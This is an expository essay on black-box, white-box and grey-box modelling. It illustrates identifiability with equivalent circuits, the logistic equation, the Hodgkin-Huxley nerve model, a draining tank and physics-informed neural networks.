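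To assume that the box contains the simplest network that fits its inputs and outputs is only a guess, and sometimes two structures are equally simple. Picking the simplest network is still sensible for somebody who wants to build one.

### Bunge's three problems

In 1963 the philosopher Mario Bunge published a general theory of black boxes. It assumes little more than that inputs come before the outputs they cause, so it applies to an economy as well as to a circuit. He distinguished three problems:

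- **Prediction:** given the properties of the box and an input, find the output.
- **Inverse prediction:** given the properties of the box and an output, find the input.
- **Explanation:** given pairs of inputs and outputs, find what kind of box could produce them.

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution and small changes in the data change that solution only slightly. Prediction usually meets these conditions, but inverse prediction and explanation often don't.

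Inverse prediction can fail because several inputs lead to the same output. If a box squares its input and the output is 9, the input could have been 3 or −3. Inverse prediction can also fail because small measurement errors grow. The smoothing circuit with a resistor, a capacitor and a time constant RC of one second shrinks a sine wave of 100 cycles per second to about 1/628 of its size. Recovering the original size requires multiplying the output by about 628, which turns a measurement error of 1 millivolt at that frequency into an error of more than 0.6 volts.

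Even for a very small black box, many internal structures can fit the same inputs and outputs. Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, counts 256 possible machines with one two-valued input, one two-valued output and one two-valued internal state. In 64 of these, the output depends only on the present input and not on the internal state. These 64 machines produce only four different input-output behaviours, so each behaviour is compatible with at least 16 different internal structures.

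### Two circuits that no outside test can separate

Idle internal states and useless branches may seem like cheating. The following two circuits have no spare parts. Each has two terminals, two resistors and one capacitor:

- **Circuit A** has a 1-ohm resistor in series with a parallel pair, which consists of another 1-ohm resistor and a 1-farad capacitor.
- **Circuit B** has a 2-ohm resistor in parallel with a series pair, which consists of another 2-ohm resistor and a ¼-farad capacitor.

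Impedance extends the idea of resistance to parts such as capacitors, whose current depends on how fast the voltage changes. For a test voltage proportional to e^(st), a resistor R has impedance R and a capacitor C has impedance 1/(sC). (Sine waves correspond to imaginary values of s.) Impedances combine as resistances do. In series they add, and in parallel the total is their product divided by their sum. Therefore

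Z_A = 1 + (1 × 1/s) / (1 + 1/s) = 1 + 1/(s + 1) = (s + 2)/(s + 1)

Z_B = 2 × (2 + 4/s) / (2 + 2 + 4/s) = (4s + 8)/(4s + 4) = (s + 2)/(s + 1)

Both circuits are linear, so if their capacitors start uncharged, their shared impedance determines their response to every signal. No test signal, including sine waves and Wiener's noise, can therefore tell them apart. For example, if someone suddenly applies 1 volt, either circuit draws a current of ½ + ½e^(−2t) amperes, which starts at 1 ampere and settles at half an ampere.

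Temperature was the missing clue in the 1949 puzzle about a cool black box, but it doesn't help tell these circuits apart, at least when measured for the box as a whole. At a steady 1 volt, each circuit gives off half a watt of heat, and the two capacitors each store 0.125 joules. The stored energy and total heat of the two circuits match at every moment of every test.

However, a single measurement inside the circuit, of the voltage across the capacitor, is enough to tell A from B. At a steady 1 volt, no current flows through either capacitor. In A, half an ampere flows through both resistors, and each has half the voltage across it. The capacitor is connected across one of them, so it holds 0.5 volts. In B, the resistor next to the capacitor carries no current and so has no voltage across it, which leaves the full 1 volt across the capacitor.

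The voltage on B's capacitor is always twice the voltage on A's, so doubling is the relabelling that makes the two circuits isomorphic in Ashby's sense. But the difference also has physical consequences. If both capacitors break down just above 10 volts, B will fail soon after the steady terminal voltage passes 10, while A will keep working until about 20. The tester could then tell the boxes apart by destroying one, though he would need to know the capacitors' rating to say which circuit he had destroyed.

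In *Phenomenological Theories*, Bunge compares observable properties to dials on the outside of a box and hypothetical properties, such as elastic strain or atomic weight, to the pieces inside. The capacitor's voltage changes from hypothetical to observable once someone connects a meter to it.

The extra meter also affects whether the box seems to have a memory. An observer who can read A's capacitor voltage, v, can calculate the current in amperes as V − v, where V is the terminal voltage at that moment, but an observer who can't read v has to use past values of V. Ashby describes two observers who disagree for this reason about whether a machine has a memory, and he sides with neither because they are observing different sets of variables.

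### Identifiability

A structure or parameter value is identifiable if the available data could distinguish it from the alternatives. Terminal measurements alone, however many and accurate, cannot show whether a box contains A or B, but adding the capacitor's voltage makes the two distinguishable.

The result depends on which designs are considered as well as on the data. Suppose a catalogue lists the box as having the design of circuit A but doesn't give the values of its three parts. Very fast signals pass freely through the capacitor and meet only the first resistor, which must be 1 ohm. A steady voltage meets both resistors, which must add up to 2 ohms. The speed at which the current settles then gives a capacitance of 1 farad. If the catalogue lists the design of circuit B instead, the same measurements give 2 ohms, 2 ohms and ¼ farad, just as precisely. Precise estimates of the parameters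 are therefore not evidence that the design is right.

Conversely, the design can be known while the values remain unidentifiable. In the sealed case with two resistors, the voltages determine only the ratio of R₂ to R₁. Measuring the input current as well identifies both values, because 12 volts drives 3 milliamperes through 1,000 and 3,000 ohms but only 1.5 milliamperes through 2,000 and 6,000 ohms.

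Some failures are due to a bad experiment rather than to the kind of data. One of Ashby's exercises concerns two boxes whose labels have come off. With α as the input and x as the output, their rules are

I: x′ = x + 1 − α
II: x′ = (1 + α)x − 2 + α

If the tester sets α to 0, the reading on box I rises by 1 at each step and the reading on box II falls by 2, so one step is enough to identify them. But if he holds α at 1 and x starts at 1, both readings stay at 1, and repeating the test won't help him tell the boxes apart. He can solve this problem by choosing a better input, but no input at the terminals can distinguish A from B.

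Opening a black box does not guarantee that its structure can be identified, because several structures may still fit the internal readings. The same difficulty affects explanations of neural networks.

### Are all real objects black boxes?

Ashby also made a much broader claim, that real objects "are in fact all Black Boxes". He argued that forces between the atoms in the metal ultimately connect a bicycle's pedal to its wheel. Nobody sees those forces, though people think they can see how a bicycle works because every link is in view. A child can learn to ride knowing only that pressing the pedals makes the wheels go round.

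This is hard to dispute as a claim about where knowledge comes from. People learn about an object by acting on it and recording what reaches them, and a voltmeter reading from inside circuit A is another entry in a protocol. Fields (2014), in *Building the Observer into the System*, draws on this part of Ashby's argument and objects that the sciences often give the observer a god's-eye view and a lot of knowledge in advance. The comparison of A and B did the same by starting from both circuit diagrams.

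We can know a bicycle's structure at the level of cogs and chain without a complete account of the metal. If the front cog has 48 teeth and the rear one 16, anyone who counts them can work out that the wheel turns three times for each turn of the pedals, that a 24-tooth rear cog would reduce this to two, and that removing the chain would reduce it to none. Looking at the bicycle also shows that a chain, rather than a rotating shaft, connects the pedals to the wheel, which measurements at the pedals and wheel alone could not establish. The atoms matter to this explanation only because they keep the metal rigid enough.

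Oddly enough, Ashby's own chapter supplies the best support for this reply. He describes a machine with five states that change as follows:

a → e, b → b, c → a, d → b, e → e

An observer who cannot distinguish a from d, or b from e, sees only three states: K (a or d), L (c) and M (b or e). He finds that K always leads to M, L to K, and M to M. He misses some distinctions, but he can still predict which of his three states comes next. Ashby calls such a simplification a homomorphism and says that this kind of knowledge can be partial and yet complete in itself. Another observer groups a, b and c together as P, and d and e as Q. He finds that P sometimes leads to P and sometimes to Q, so his simplification does not let him predict what follows P.

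Whether someone can ignore the finer detail thus depends on the machine and has to be checked. Bridge builders can treat girders as units because, as Ashby remarks, the nature of girders permits it. He also warns against carrying conclusions from one level to another. Stretched rubber contracts because its molecules jostle one another into shorter shapes. A single molecule does not contract when stretched and released, yet chemists spent years looking for what made it contract.

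Ashby is right that no object is white at every level, but this is a poor reason to call every object black. Using the same label for circuit A with its case shut and circuit A with a voltmeter across the capacitor obscures a clear difference between them. The mathematician Edward Moore, whom Nizami quotes, took a more modest view in 1956, calling the rule against opening a machine "a somewhat artificial restriction" and comparing it to the difference between a psychiatrist and a brain surgeon.

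### Black boxes inside white ones

The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville developed Ashby's ideas in a more sceptical direction. His best-known paper on the subject, *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* (Glanville, 1982), uses "white" for a box whose workings an observer believes he knows, which is not what Wiener meant. On Nizami's reading, the two black boxes are a black box and its observer, and the white box is the whole system they form. The two whiten each other by interacting, while the system stays black to anyone outside it. This is a thesis about observers, so it does not directly support the idea, suggested by the title, that mechanisms contain ever smaller unknown mechanisms.

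By 2009 Glanville had come closer to that idea. In *Darkening the Black Box*, he holds that each black box may consist of further black boxes and their observers. He adds that an observer can test only whether an account works, not whether it is true, and that whitening is "illusory" because consistent behaviour in the past may not continue.

That last point is correct, but it is the general problem of induction. It applies to Ashby's table as much as to a circuit diagram, so it cannot show that inside knowledge is less secure than outside knowledge. The point about truth is stronger for a box that really is closed. *Cybernetics and Ethics* (2024) describes cyberneticians as whitening a box once they have a viable mechanism to link its inputs and outputs, even though the actual mechanism remains unknown. By this standard, an engineer could whiten a sealed circuit B by modelling it as circuit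 A. His model would match the behaviour at the terminals but be wrong about the capacitor. Once he could measure the capacitor, he would find that the result fits circuit B and not circuit A.

Nizami reverses Glanville's title, arguing that every black box has two or more white boxes at its core. He uses the example of a machine whose responses depend on a hidden state. Given the input sequence U, S, A, it outputs 111 or 000 depending on its starting state, so it looks unpredictable. Yet two fixed tables describe it completely, one for the output and one for the next state, and Nizami treats each table as a simple, predictable machine.

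The weakness here is that a table describes behaviour and need not correspond to a part. Circuits A and B have the same description at their terminals, so that description doesn't show which parts either contains. Nizami also presumes that the box at the core is made of predictable machines, and so partly assumes that there are white boxes at the core.

A white box in Wiener's sense can have black boxes as parts, so it makes little difference whether the recursion ends in black boxes or white ones. His white box follows a definite structural plan, and a plan for a circuit specifies resistors and capacitors, not the arrangement of their atoms. Ashby himself pointed out that an observer who has studied several black boxes separately and then couples them in a known pattern can predict the behaviour of the whole. An engineer who builds circuit B knows that its capacitor will settle at 1 volt,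 even without knowing what the capacitor is made of.

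## Phenomenological and mechanistic models

A phenomenological model describes how observed quantities vary together without representing what produces them. A mechanistic model represents the parts and interactions that produce the behaviour. The impedance formula that circuits A and B share is a phenomenological model of both. A diagram of circuit A is a mechanistic model of A. It misrepresents the parts and interactions inside B, although it agrees with every measurement at B's terminals.

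Bunge called a theory a black-box theory if all its variables are external and describe the system as a whole. Some external properties, such as a body's shape, are visible, while others, such as temperature, have to be measured with instruments. His examples of phenomenological theories were thermodynamics and stimulus–response psychology, which relates what happens to an animal to what the animal does. The law connecting a gas's pressure, volume and temperature fits his definition, unlike a theory that derives the pressure from molecules hitting the walls.

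Bunge preferred the term "black box" because he found "phenomenological" highly equivocal, and later usage supports his view. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, whom Podnieks quotes, wrote in 1983 that phenomenological laws are true of real objects, or might be, while fundamental laws are true only of the objects in a model.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, the usual reference for mechanistic models, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if there is a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of the mechanism. The variables should correspond to the mechanism's components, activities or properties, and the mathematical dependencies between variables should correspond to causal relations. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had a similar idea in 1943. According to Podnieks,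 he counted a physical system as a model of a process if the two worked alike in the respects being considered. This qualification is sensible because no model matches its object in every respect.

### One curve from three mechanisms

The logistic equation describes growth that starts fast and levels off:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the amount of whatever is growing, r is its initial growth rate and K is the level at which growth stops. If N starts at N₀, the solution is

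N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

With N₀ = 10, K = 1,000 and r = 0.5 per day, N reaches 500 after about 9.2 days and 990 after about 18.4. At least three different processes can produce this curve.

- **Crowding.** Each insect in a jar produces 0.6 offspring a day on average. Its daily risk of death is 0.1 plus 0.0005 for every insect in the jar. Then dN/dt = 0.5N − 0.0005N², which is the logistic equation with r = 0.5 and K = 1,000.
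- **Infection.** A closed town has 1,000 residents, and nobody recovers or dies. Each infected person has 0.5 contacts a day that could pass on the infection, with residents picked at random. A fraction 1 − N/1,000 of these contacts are still healthy, so the number of infected people follows the same equation.
- **An autocatalytic reaction.** A molecule of X turns a molecule of A into another X, at the rate k·A·X. The total of A and X stays at K = 1,000 units, so dX/dt = kX(K − X). With k = 0.0005, this is again the logistic equation with r = kK = 0.5.

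The daily values of N alone, however accurate, do not show which process produced them. Even for the jar, the curve does not show whether crowding raises the death rate or lowers the birth rate.

Removing half of N when it is close to 1,000 can separate the three cases. The insects start breeding back at about 125 a day. If 500 infected people leave the town, everyone who remains is already infected, so the number stays at 500. N also stays at 500 in the flask, because there is no A left to convert. The equation with K fixed at 1,000 gives 125 a day in all three cases, which is wrong for the town and the flask. Correcting it for the town requires knowing that K is the number of residents, which has fallen to 500.

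The town and the flask differ in how r responds to a larger total. In a town of 2,000 where people have as many contacts as before, r is still 0.5. In the flask, doubling the total amount of A and X in the same volume doubles r to 1, since r = kK.

Whether the logistic equation is phenomenological or mechanistic therefore depends on what its symbols stand for. It is mechanistic when they stand for parts and processes in the system being modelled. Whether they do is a factual question that a good fit to the data does not settle.

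### The nerve impulse

Philosophers have argued most about Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, which is harder to classify. In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction and Excitation in Nerve* (1952), the two Cambridge physiologists modelled the impulse in a giant nerve fibre of the squid. An impulse, or action potential, is a brief spike in the voltage across the fibre's membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley had studied the membrane with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen level and records the current needed to keep it there.

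They represented a patch of membrane as a circuit. A capacitor sits in parallel with three branches, one for sodium ions, one for potassium ions and one for a small leak of other ions. The total current through the patch is

I = C·dV/dt + g_K·n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na·m³h(V − V_Na) + g_l(V − V_l)

Here V is the membrane voltage, measured from its resting value, and C is the capacitance. V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which the corresponding currents stop. The constants g_K and g_Na are the largest possible conductances for potassium and sodium. Conductance is the inverse of resistance.

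Much of the model stood for things that Hodgkin and Huxley could measure or manipulate. For example, they could alter the sodium current by changing the sodium in the surrounding fluid. They could not measure or manipulate n, m and h in this way. Each of these quantities lies between 0 and 1 and changes with voltage and time, and together they determine how much of the maximum conductance is available. Hodgkin and Huxley saw little hope of calculating the available conductance from first principles, so they looked for equations that were reasonably accurate and simple enough to use.

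For potassium, the difficulty was that the conductance rises with a delay after a change in voltage but falls without one when the voltage returns. A fourth power does both. If n climbs from 0 towards 1 as 1 − e^(−t), it has covered 39% of the distance at t = 0.5, while n⁴ has covered only about 2%. On the way down, n⁴ falls as e^(−4t), with no delay. The equation for n is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

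where α and β depend only on the voltage. At a clamped voltage they are constant, so Hodgkin and Huxley could work them out from the final level of the conductance and the speed of its approach. They repeated this at many voltages and drew smooth curves through the results:

α = 0.01(V + 10) / (e^((V+10)/10) − 1)
β = 0.125·e^(V/80)

These are rates per millisecond at 6.3°C, with V in millivolts and negative when the inside of the fibre becomes more positive. At rest, V = 0 and n settles at about 0.32, so the potassium conductance, which is proportional to n⁴, is about 1% of its maximum. At V = −100, n settles at 0.96 and the conductance rises to about 86% of its maximum.

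Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical interpretation in which potassium might cross only where four similar particles have all moved into a certain position, and n is the proportion of particles in that position. For sodium, three activating molecules would have to be in place and one blocking molecule out of the way, which would give m³h. But they also said that they could have described sodium with one variable and a more complicated equation, and that they chose two variables because that approach was simpler to apply to the results.

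They then solved the full equation for a fibre whose voltage was free to change. To find the speed of an impulse, they had to guess a value and calculate the voltage step by step. The voltage diverged towards plus infinity if the guess was too low and towards minus infinity if it was too high, and it returned to its resting value only if the guess was right.

The results agreed well with the height, shape and speed of the spike in a real nerve, and with the period afterwards when the nerve is hard to excite. They also reproduced the way a nerve fires when an experimenter switches off a current that had been making its inside more negative. Hodgkin and Huxley took all the constants from voltage-clamp records and did not adjust any of them to fit these other phenomena. However, the calculated spike was slightly too pointed because the potassium conductance rose too early, and the calculated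 exchange of potassium per impulse was too large.

Near the end of the paper, Hodgkin and Huxley warned against taking this agreement as evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of the changes in permeability. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have described the changes equally well. They did consider it established that permeability changes of this kind are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena they had fitted.

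### What ion-channel research added

*The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of the 1952 papers mentions ion channels. The word was still controversial between 1965 and 1973, when prominent scientists at meetings of the Biophysical Society would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications, according to recollections quoted by Craver in *When mechanistic models explain*. In 1976 Neher and Sakmann confirmed that channels exist, and in 1998 MacKinnon's group crystallized a potassium channel, according to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*.

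The speculation about particles turned out to be partly right. Levy explains in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that the potassium channel does have four subunits that change shape as it opens. But they form a water-filled passage that twists open, rather than travelling from one side of the membrane to the other.

Hodgkin and Huxley's use of the fourth power did not reveal the four subunits. They said that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but that they had not thought the improvement worth the complication. *Enhancing the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2015) reports that the sixth power gave the best fit to potassium data from later experiments by Cole and Moore. Using the best-fitting exponent to count the particles would therefore have given six.

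In 1973, Armstrong, Bezanilla and Rojas tested the blocking molecule by putting enzymes inside the nerve fibre. The enzymes removed the sodium current's inactivation, the process that h describes, but not the current itself. Inactivation was therefore a separate process, as the equations implied. However, it was not sensitive to voltage in the way the equation for h required, according to *Potential Controversies* (2017), a philosophical paper on the model.

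### Does the model explain the impulse?

Craver thinks the equations alone do not explain the action potential. He compares them to Ptolemy's planetary models, in which circles moving on circles predict where a planet will appear without showing why it moves. In his terms, the particles were a "how-possibly" model, a conjecture about parts that could produce the behaviour, and an explanation needs a "how-actually" model. Craver grants that Hodgkin and Huxley knew more than their equations contained. They knew that ions cross the membrane and carry current, which gave them a sketch of the mechanism, but the sketch left out how the membrane changes its permeability.

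He also argues that an equation does not by itself distinguish causes from effects. For a pendulum making small swings, the period is 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. One can rearrange this to calculate the length from the period, even though the causal influence runs only from length to period. Craver (2008), in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, uses this example to argue against the view that deriving a phenomenon from physical laws is enough to explain it.

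This argument is right about equations alone, but Hodgkin and Huxley published theirs alongside causal claims. *Potential Controversies* collects passages in which they say, for example, that the entry of sodium causes the rising phase of the spike. The paper interprets their disclaimer as meaning only that the evidence did not favour their equations over alternatives. It also distinguishes fitting an arbitrary curve from estimating the rates in a system whose general layout one has already proposed, and puts n, m and h in the second category. Its best argument, based on the 1973 experiment, is that the equation for h could turn out to be wrong about an intervention, so it must have been a claim about the nerve.

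Levy accepts that the molecular details were missing but denies that this was a defect. On his reading, Hodgkin and Huxley left them out deliberately to explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events. Suppose a patch of membrane has 1,000 potassium channels, each open with probability 0.86. About 860 will be open at any moment, give or take 11, so the patch will have a steady conductance. The explanation doesn't depend on whether a channel opens by twisting or by letting a particle move aside.

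The dispute is easier to settle if different parts of the model can be of different kinds. The model is mechanistic about the currents and largely phenomenological about what makes the conductances change, which is also the most natural reading of Hodgkin and Huxley's two statements together. The model explains why the voltage rises when sodium enters and falls when potassium leaves, but not how a change in voltage opens a path for sodium. Craver is right that channel research filled a gap, but his comparison with Ptolemy fits n, m and h much better than the circuit.

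### Interventions and new conditions

Craver wants models to represent mechanisms mainly because researchers can use such models to answer more questions about what would happen if something changed. In the nerve model, V_Na depends on the ratio of the sodium concentration outside the fibre to that inside. A tenfold cut in the outside concentration shifts V_Na by about 55 millivolts at 6.3°C. Since the peak of the spike comes close to V_Na, the spike should be much lower. Researchers can calculate its new height from the model without refitting it, but they could not calculate it from a table of recorded spikes.

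One of Craver's illustrations is less convincing. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut, and they kept doing so after Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap on top and made it harmless. Craver takes this to show how much they lost by not understanding the trap. They do seem to have followed a rule without understanding it, but either end would have worked with the tube turned over, so following the rule did them no harm in this test.

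Phenomenological models can also work outside the range of the data used to fit them. Balmer's formula gives wavelengths of light from hydrogen, in units of a ten-billionth of a metre, as

λ = 3645.6 · n²/(n² − 4)

For n = 3, Balmer's formula gives a wavelength of about 6,562 ångströms, which is red light, and it also gives correct wavelengths for larger whole numbers. Balmer had no mechanism to explain the spectral lines, and his formula cannot predict how an intervention, such as applying a magnetic field, would change them.

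A mechanistic model has this advantage only if its mechanism is right. Hodgkin and Huxley started with the idea that a negatively charged carrier molecule moves sodium across the membrane, and calculations based on it agreed reasonably well with one set of measurements. But once they knew how slowly the sodium current builds up, the idea implied a large outward current before the inward one. Their experiments showed no sign of this outward current, so they dropped this version of the carrier.

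Missing information can make a model's predictions as inaccurate as a wrong mechanism can. Suppose that 300 of the town's 1,000 residents are immune and nobody knows it. A modeller who understands contagion and sets K to the number of residents will predict 1,000 infections, but someone who fits a logistic curve to an earlier outbreak in the same town will correctly predict 700.

Even a largely correct mechanistic model can leave out important processes. The 1952 equations cover only the short-term behaviour of a squid fibre removed from the animal. Such a fibre gradually runs down as potassium leaks out and sodium leaks in. Hodgkin and Huxley pointed out that a living nerve must have another process that prevents this, but their model has no term for it.

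### Explanations that leave out the parts

Some philosophers doubt that an explanation must describe a system's parts. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein defended dynamical explanations in *After the Philosophy of Mind* (2008), arguing that equations describing how a system changes over time can explain it if they also predict what would have happened in other circumstances.

A favourite example is the model of finger movements that Haken, Kelso and Bunz published in 1985. Ask someone to move both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and to speed up gradually. At some point the movement switches to a mirror-image pattern, in which the fingers move towards each other and apart. The model has one variable, φ, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

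dφ/dt = −a·sin φ − 2b·sin 2φ

The mirror-image pattern is φ = 0 and the parallel one is φ = π. Near π, a small disturbance δ follows dδ/dt = −(4b − a)δ, so it dies away only if b/a is greater than ¼. Faster movement corresponds to a smaller b/a. Once the ratio drops below ¼, the parallel pattern becomes unstable and the fingers switch to the mirror-image one. The mirror-image pattern is stable at every speed, which is why people don't switch the other way. The equation also implies slower recovery before the switch. With a = 1, a disturbance dies away fifteen times more slowly at b = 0.3 than at b = 1.

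Kaplan and Craver discuss this model, and their condition implies that it only redescribes the movements unless its elements map onto parts of the mechanism. The equation doesn't specify what a and b stand for in the brain or the muscles. Still, calling it a redescription seems too dismissive, because the equation connects the switch, its one-way direction and the slow recovery, which a bare description of the fingers would list separately. But it doesn't help with other interventions. For example, a doctor couldn't use it to predict how an injury to a particular nerve would affect the movement.

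Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defended a different kind of explanation in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a computer model of a fluid in which identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. Real fluids do not work this way, but their average flow is the same. Batterman and Rice think the model explains the flow because one can show why most of the differences between the grid and a real fluid do not affect it. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2014), Ross argues that a model used in neuroscience explains in this way and does not fit the mechanists' framework. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) raises a similar difficulty about calculations that recur in different parts of the nervous system, such as dividing a cell's response by the combined activity of its neighbours.

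The logistic curve shows the appeal of this view. A jar of insects, an infected town and a flask of chemicals all follow one equation because, in each, growth per unit falls linearly as N rises, which is enough to produce the curve. A full account of insect deaths would obscure this explanation. But the explanation doesn't help predict what will happen after removing half the insects, which requires knowing how the three cases differ.

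Mechanists can accept much of this. Ross attributes to Kaplan and Craver the further claim that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant detail. But a detail that makes no difference to the behaviour in question is not relevant, so a mechanist can leave it out too. Craver says that a description with every detail would be useless to human beings, and that the right amount depends on what the model is for. The two sides still disagree about whether showing that a detail makes no difference is itself an explanation. It clearly is when the question is why different systems behave alike. In 2006 Craver allowed that perhaps not all explanations are mechanistic, and the 2011 condition would have been more plausible with the same allowance.

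### Readability and match to mechanism

When people call a model a white box today, they may mean that a person can follow its calculation, or that its structure matches that of the thing it models. A model can have either property without the other.

Take an invented formula that predicts tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres from a barometer reading P and a humidity reading H:

rainfall = 0.5 × (1,020 − P) + 0.1 × (H − 50)

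With P = 1,000 and H = 80, the formula gives 13 millimetres of rain, 10 from the barometer reading and 3 from the humidity. Anyone can check this and see which reading contributed more. But the formula doesn't represent how rain forms, and moving the barometer's needle to 1,020 would not prevent rain. The breakdown shows how the formula reached 13 but doesn't explain why it rains.

Conversely, a detailed simulation can represent a real mechanism and still be hard to understand. A simulation of 100,000 nerve cells, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations and realistic connections to the others, would have at least 400,000 changing variables. Even if every variable corresponded to something in real tissue, a person could check any single step with a calculator and still have no idea why the simulated tissue ended up in one state rather than another. Hodgkin and Huxley remarked that, even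 for a single fibre, it was usually impossible to tell in advance how changing one of their equations would affect the solution.

People who use "white box" to mean "mechanistic" require a model's internal structure to match that of the system it represents. Kalmykov and Kalmykov, who build ecological models from simple rules on a grid, hold that a fully mechanistic model must also be discrete and deterministic. None of these requirements comes from Wiener, whose white boxes did not have to resemble the inside of the systems they imitated. If he had connected his bank of circuits to a squid's nerve and let the coefficients settle, the result would have been a white box in his sense and a phenomenological model of the nerve.

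## Grey-box models that combine known laws with fitted parts

A grey-box model takes part of its structure from known laws and the rest from fitting to data. Most working models are grey because engineers rarely know every constant in a machine, while a model built from data alone needs measurements from every condition in which it will be used. In this section, "white" means derived from the known laws of the system being modelled. This is close to "mechanistic" and differs from Wiener's use of the word.

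There is also a statistical reason to mix the two. The control engineer Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, splits the expected squared error of a fitted model into two parts:

W = B + V

B, the squared bias, is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because no model in the chosen set is quite right. V, the variance, is due to noise in a limited number of readings. A more flexible set of models has a smaller B but a larger V. Ljung quotes a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike for the cost of this flexibility. If a model has d fitted parameters and N readings, its expected mean-square error on new data is about

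(1 + d/N) / (1 − d/N)

times its error on the data used to fit it. With 100 readings, this factor is 1.02 for one parameter and 3 for 50. Physical knowledge lets a modeller get by with few parameters and still have a good model among the candidates.

### From snow-white to pit-black

Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, rank models by how much knowledge of the system goes into them:

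| Shade | What the modeller puts in |
|---|---|
| Snow-white | All equations and constants, from physics |
| Off-white | All equations, with some constants fitted |
| Smoke-grey | Rough physical reasoning, such as a better choice of input |
| Steel-grey | Linear approximations, each for a small range of conditions |
| Slate-grey | Blocks in a chosen order, some linear with memory and some non-linear without |
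| Black | A flexible function with many fitted parameters |
| Pit-black | Only stored readings, from which it predicts by similarity |

Even rough physical reasoning can make a fitted model much more accurate. At a pulp mill in Skutskär, Sweden, a linear model of a buffer vessel scored 21.1% on a scale where 100% is a perfect match. Pulp passes through the vessel faster when the flow is high or the level is low, so the modellers replaced clock time with a time scale based on flow and level. A linear model on the new scale scored 60.4%. For a hydraulic crane that lifts logs, adding one non-linear block at the input raised the score from 42% to 72%. The physical explanation, that force levels off as hydraulic pressure rises, came afterwards.

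Wiener's general-purpose white box, a bank of filters followed by polynomials, would be nearly black on this scale. Its designer knows every circuit in it but builds in no knowledge of the system it will imitate.

### A draining water tank

Take a tank with straight walls, a floor area A of 1 square metre and a hole of area a = 10 square centimetres at the bottom. By conservation of mass, the water the tank loses is the water that leaves through the hole. By Torricelli's law, water leaves a small hole at the speed √(2gh), where h is the water level and g the acceleration due to gravity. Together they give

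dh/dt = −k√h, with k = C·(a/A)·√(2g)

The snow-white model assumes an ideal jet, so C is 1. This makes k about 0.27, with h in metres and time in minutes, and a tank filled to 1 metre empties in 7.5 minutes.

Suppose the real tank takes 12.5 minutes to empty, because friction slows the water and the jet narrows as it leaves the hole. The modeller keeps both laws and fits C, which gives C = 0.6 and k = 0.16. This off-white model works well outside its data. For example, if the area of the hole doubles and C stays the same, k doubles and the tank empties in 6.25 minutes. But if a long, thin hose is attached, friction can make the flow proportional to h instead of √h. A computer will still find a best-fitting C, but it will no longer correspond to any physical property of the tank.

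Now suppose the modeller doesn't trust Torricelli's law and learns the whole outflow law from data:

dh/dt = −f(h)

The modeller still assumes conservation of mass and that the outflow depends only on the level. If the readings cover levels from 0.5 to 1 metre, the straight line f(h) = 0.066 + 0.094h fits the true outflow to within about 1.5% over that range. But the line is 38% too high at 4 metres, and it gives an outflow of 66 litres a minute when the tank is empty (h = 0). A neural network would produce a curve instead of a line, but the readings would not constrain that curve below 0.5 metres either.

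The known part is still useful. If a tap adds 130 litres a minute, the modeller adds 0.13 to the right-hand side. The model then predicts that the level will settle at 0.68 metres, close to the true 0.66, though none of the data involved a tap. A black-box model that predicts each reading from earlier ones would need new data to predict this. With the tap at 50 litres a minute, the grey-box model fails again, because its learned outflow never drops that low. The true level settles at about 10 centimetres, and one reading taken then would expose the error. Aguirre (2019), in *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification*, counts such steady-state data, along with symmetries, as auxiliary information that makes a model grey.

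Schoukens and Ljung describe a real version from Uppsala, in which a pump fills an upper tank that drains into a lower one. Apart from noise and overflow, the model is

dx₁/dt = −k₁√x₁ + k₄u
dx₂/dt = k₂√x₁ − k₃√x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the two water levels and u is the pump voltage. With overflow included and the constants fitted, the error on test data was 5.93%. Adding two terms for losses in the flow reduced it to 1.78%, a far bigger improvement than such losses could account for. The new terms were also compensating for other faults in the model, so their coefficients were not measurements of loss.

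A black-box model of the same tanks was much less accurate at simulation than at short-term prediction. Its error was 4.62% when it simulated the level from the pump voltage alone, but 0.057% when it also received the measured levels and predicted only one reading (four seconds) ahead.

### Physics-informed neural networks

In a physics-informed neural network, the known equation enters the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis introduced the method under this name in papers of 2017 and 2019. The usual loss, as *VERaiPHY* (2026) gives it, is

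L(θ) = L_data(θ) + λ·L_phys(θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters. L_data measures the misfit to the readings, L_phys measures how badly the network's output violates the equation, and λ sets the balance. For the tank, the network would take a time t and return a level h_θ(t), and L_phys would be the average of (dh_θ/dt + k√h_θ)² over a set of times. Some of these can be times without readings, which makes the method useful when data are sparse.

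Here the modeller knows the equation and fits a network to its solution. Training penalises the network for violating the equation, but only at selected times. If those times cover only the first five minutes, the level the network predicts at minute ten could be almost anything, even though an ordinary step-by-step calculation with the same equation would get it right.

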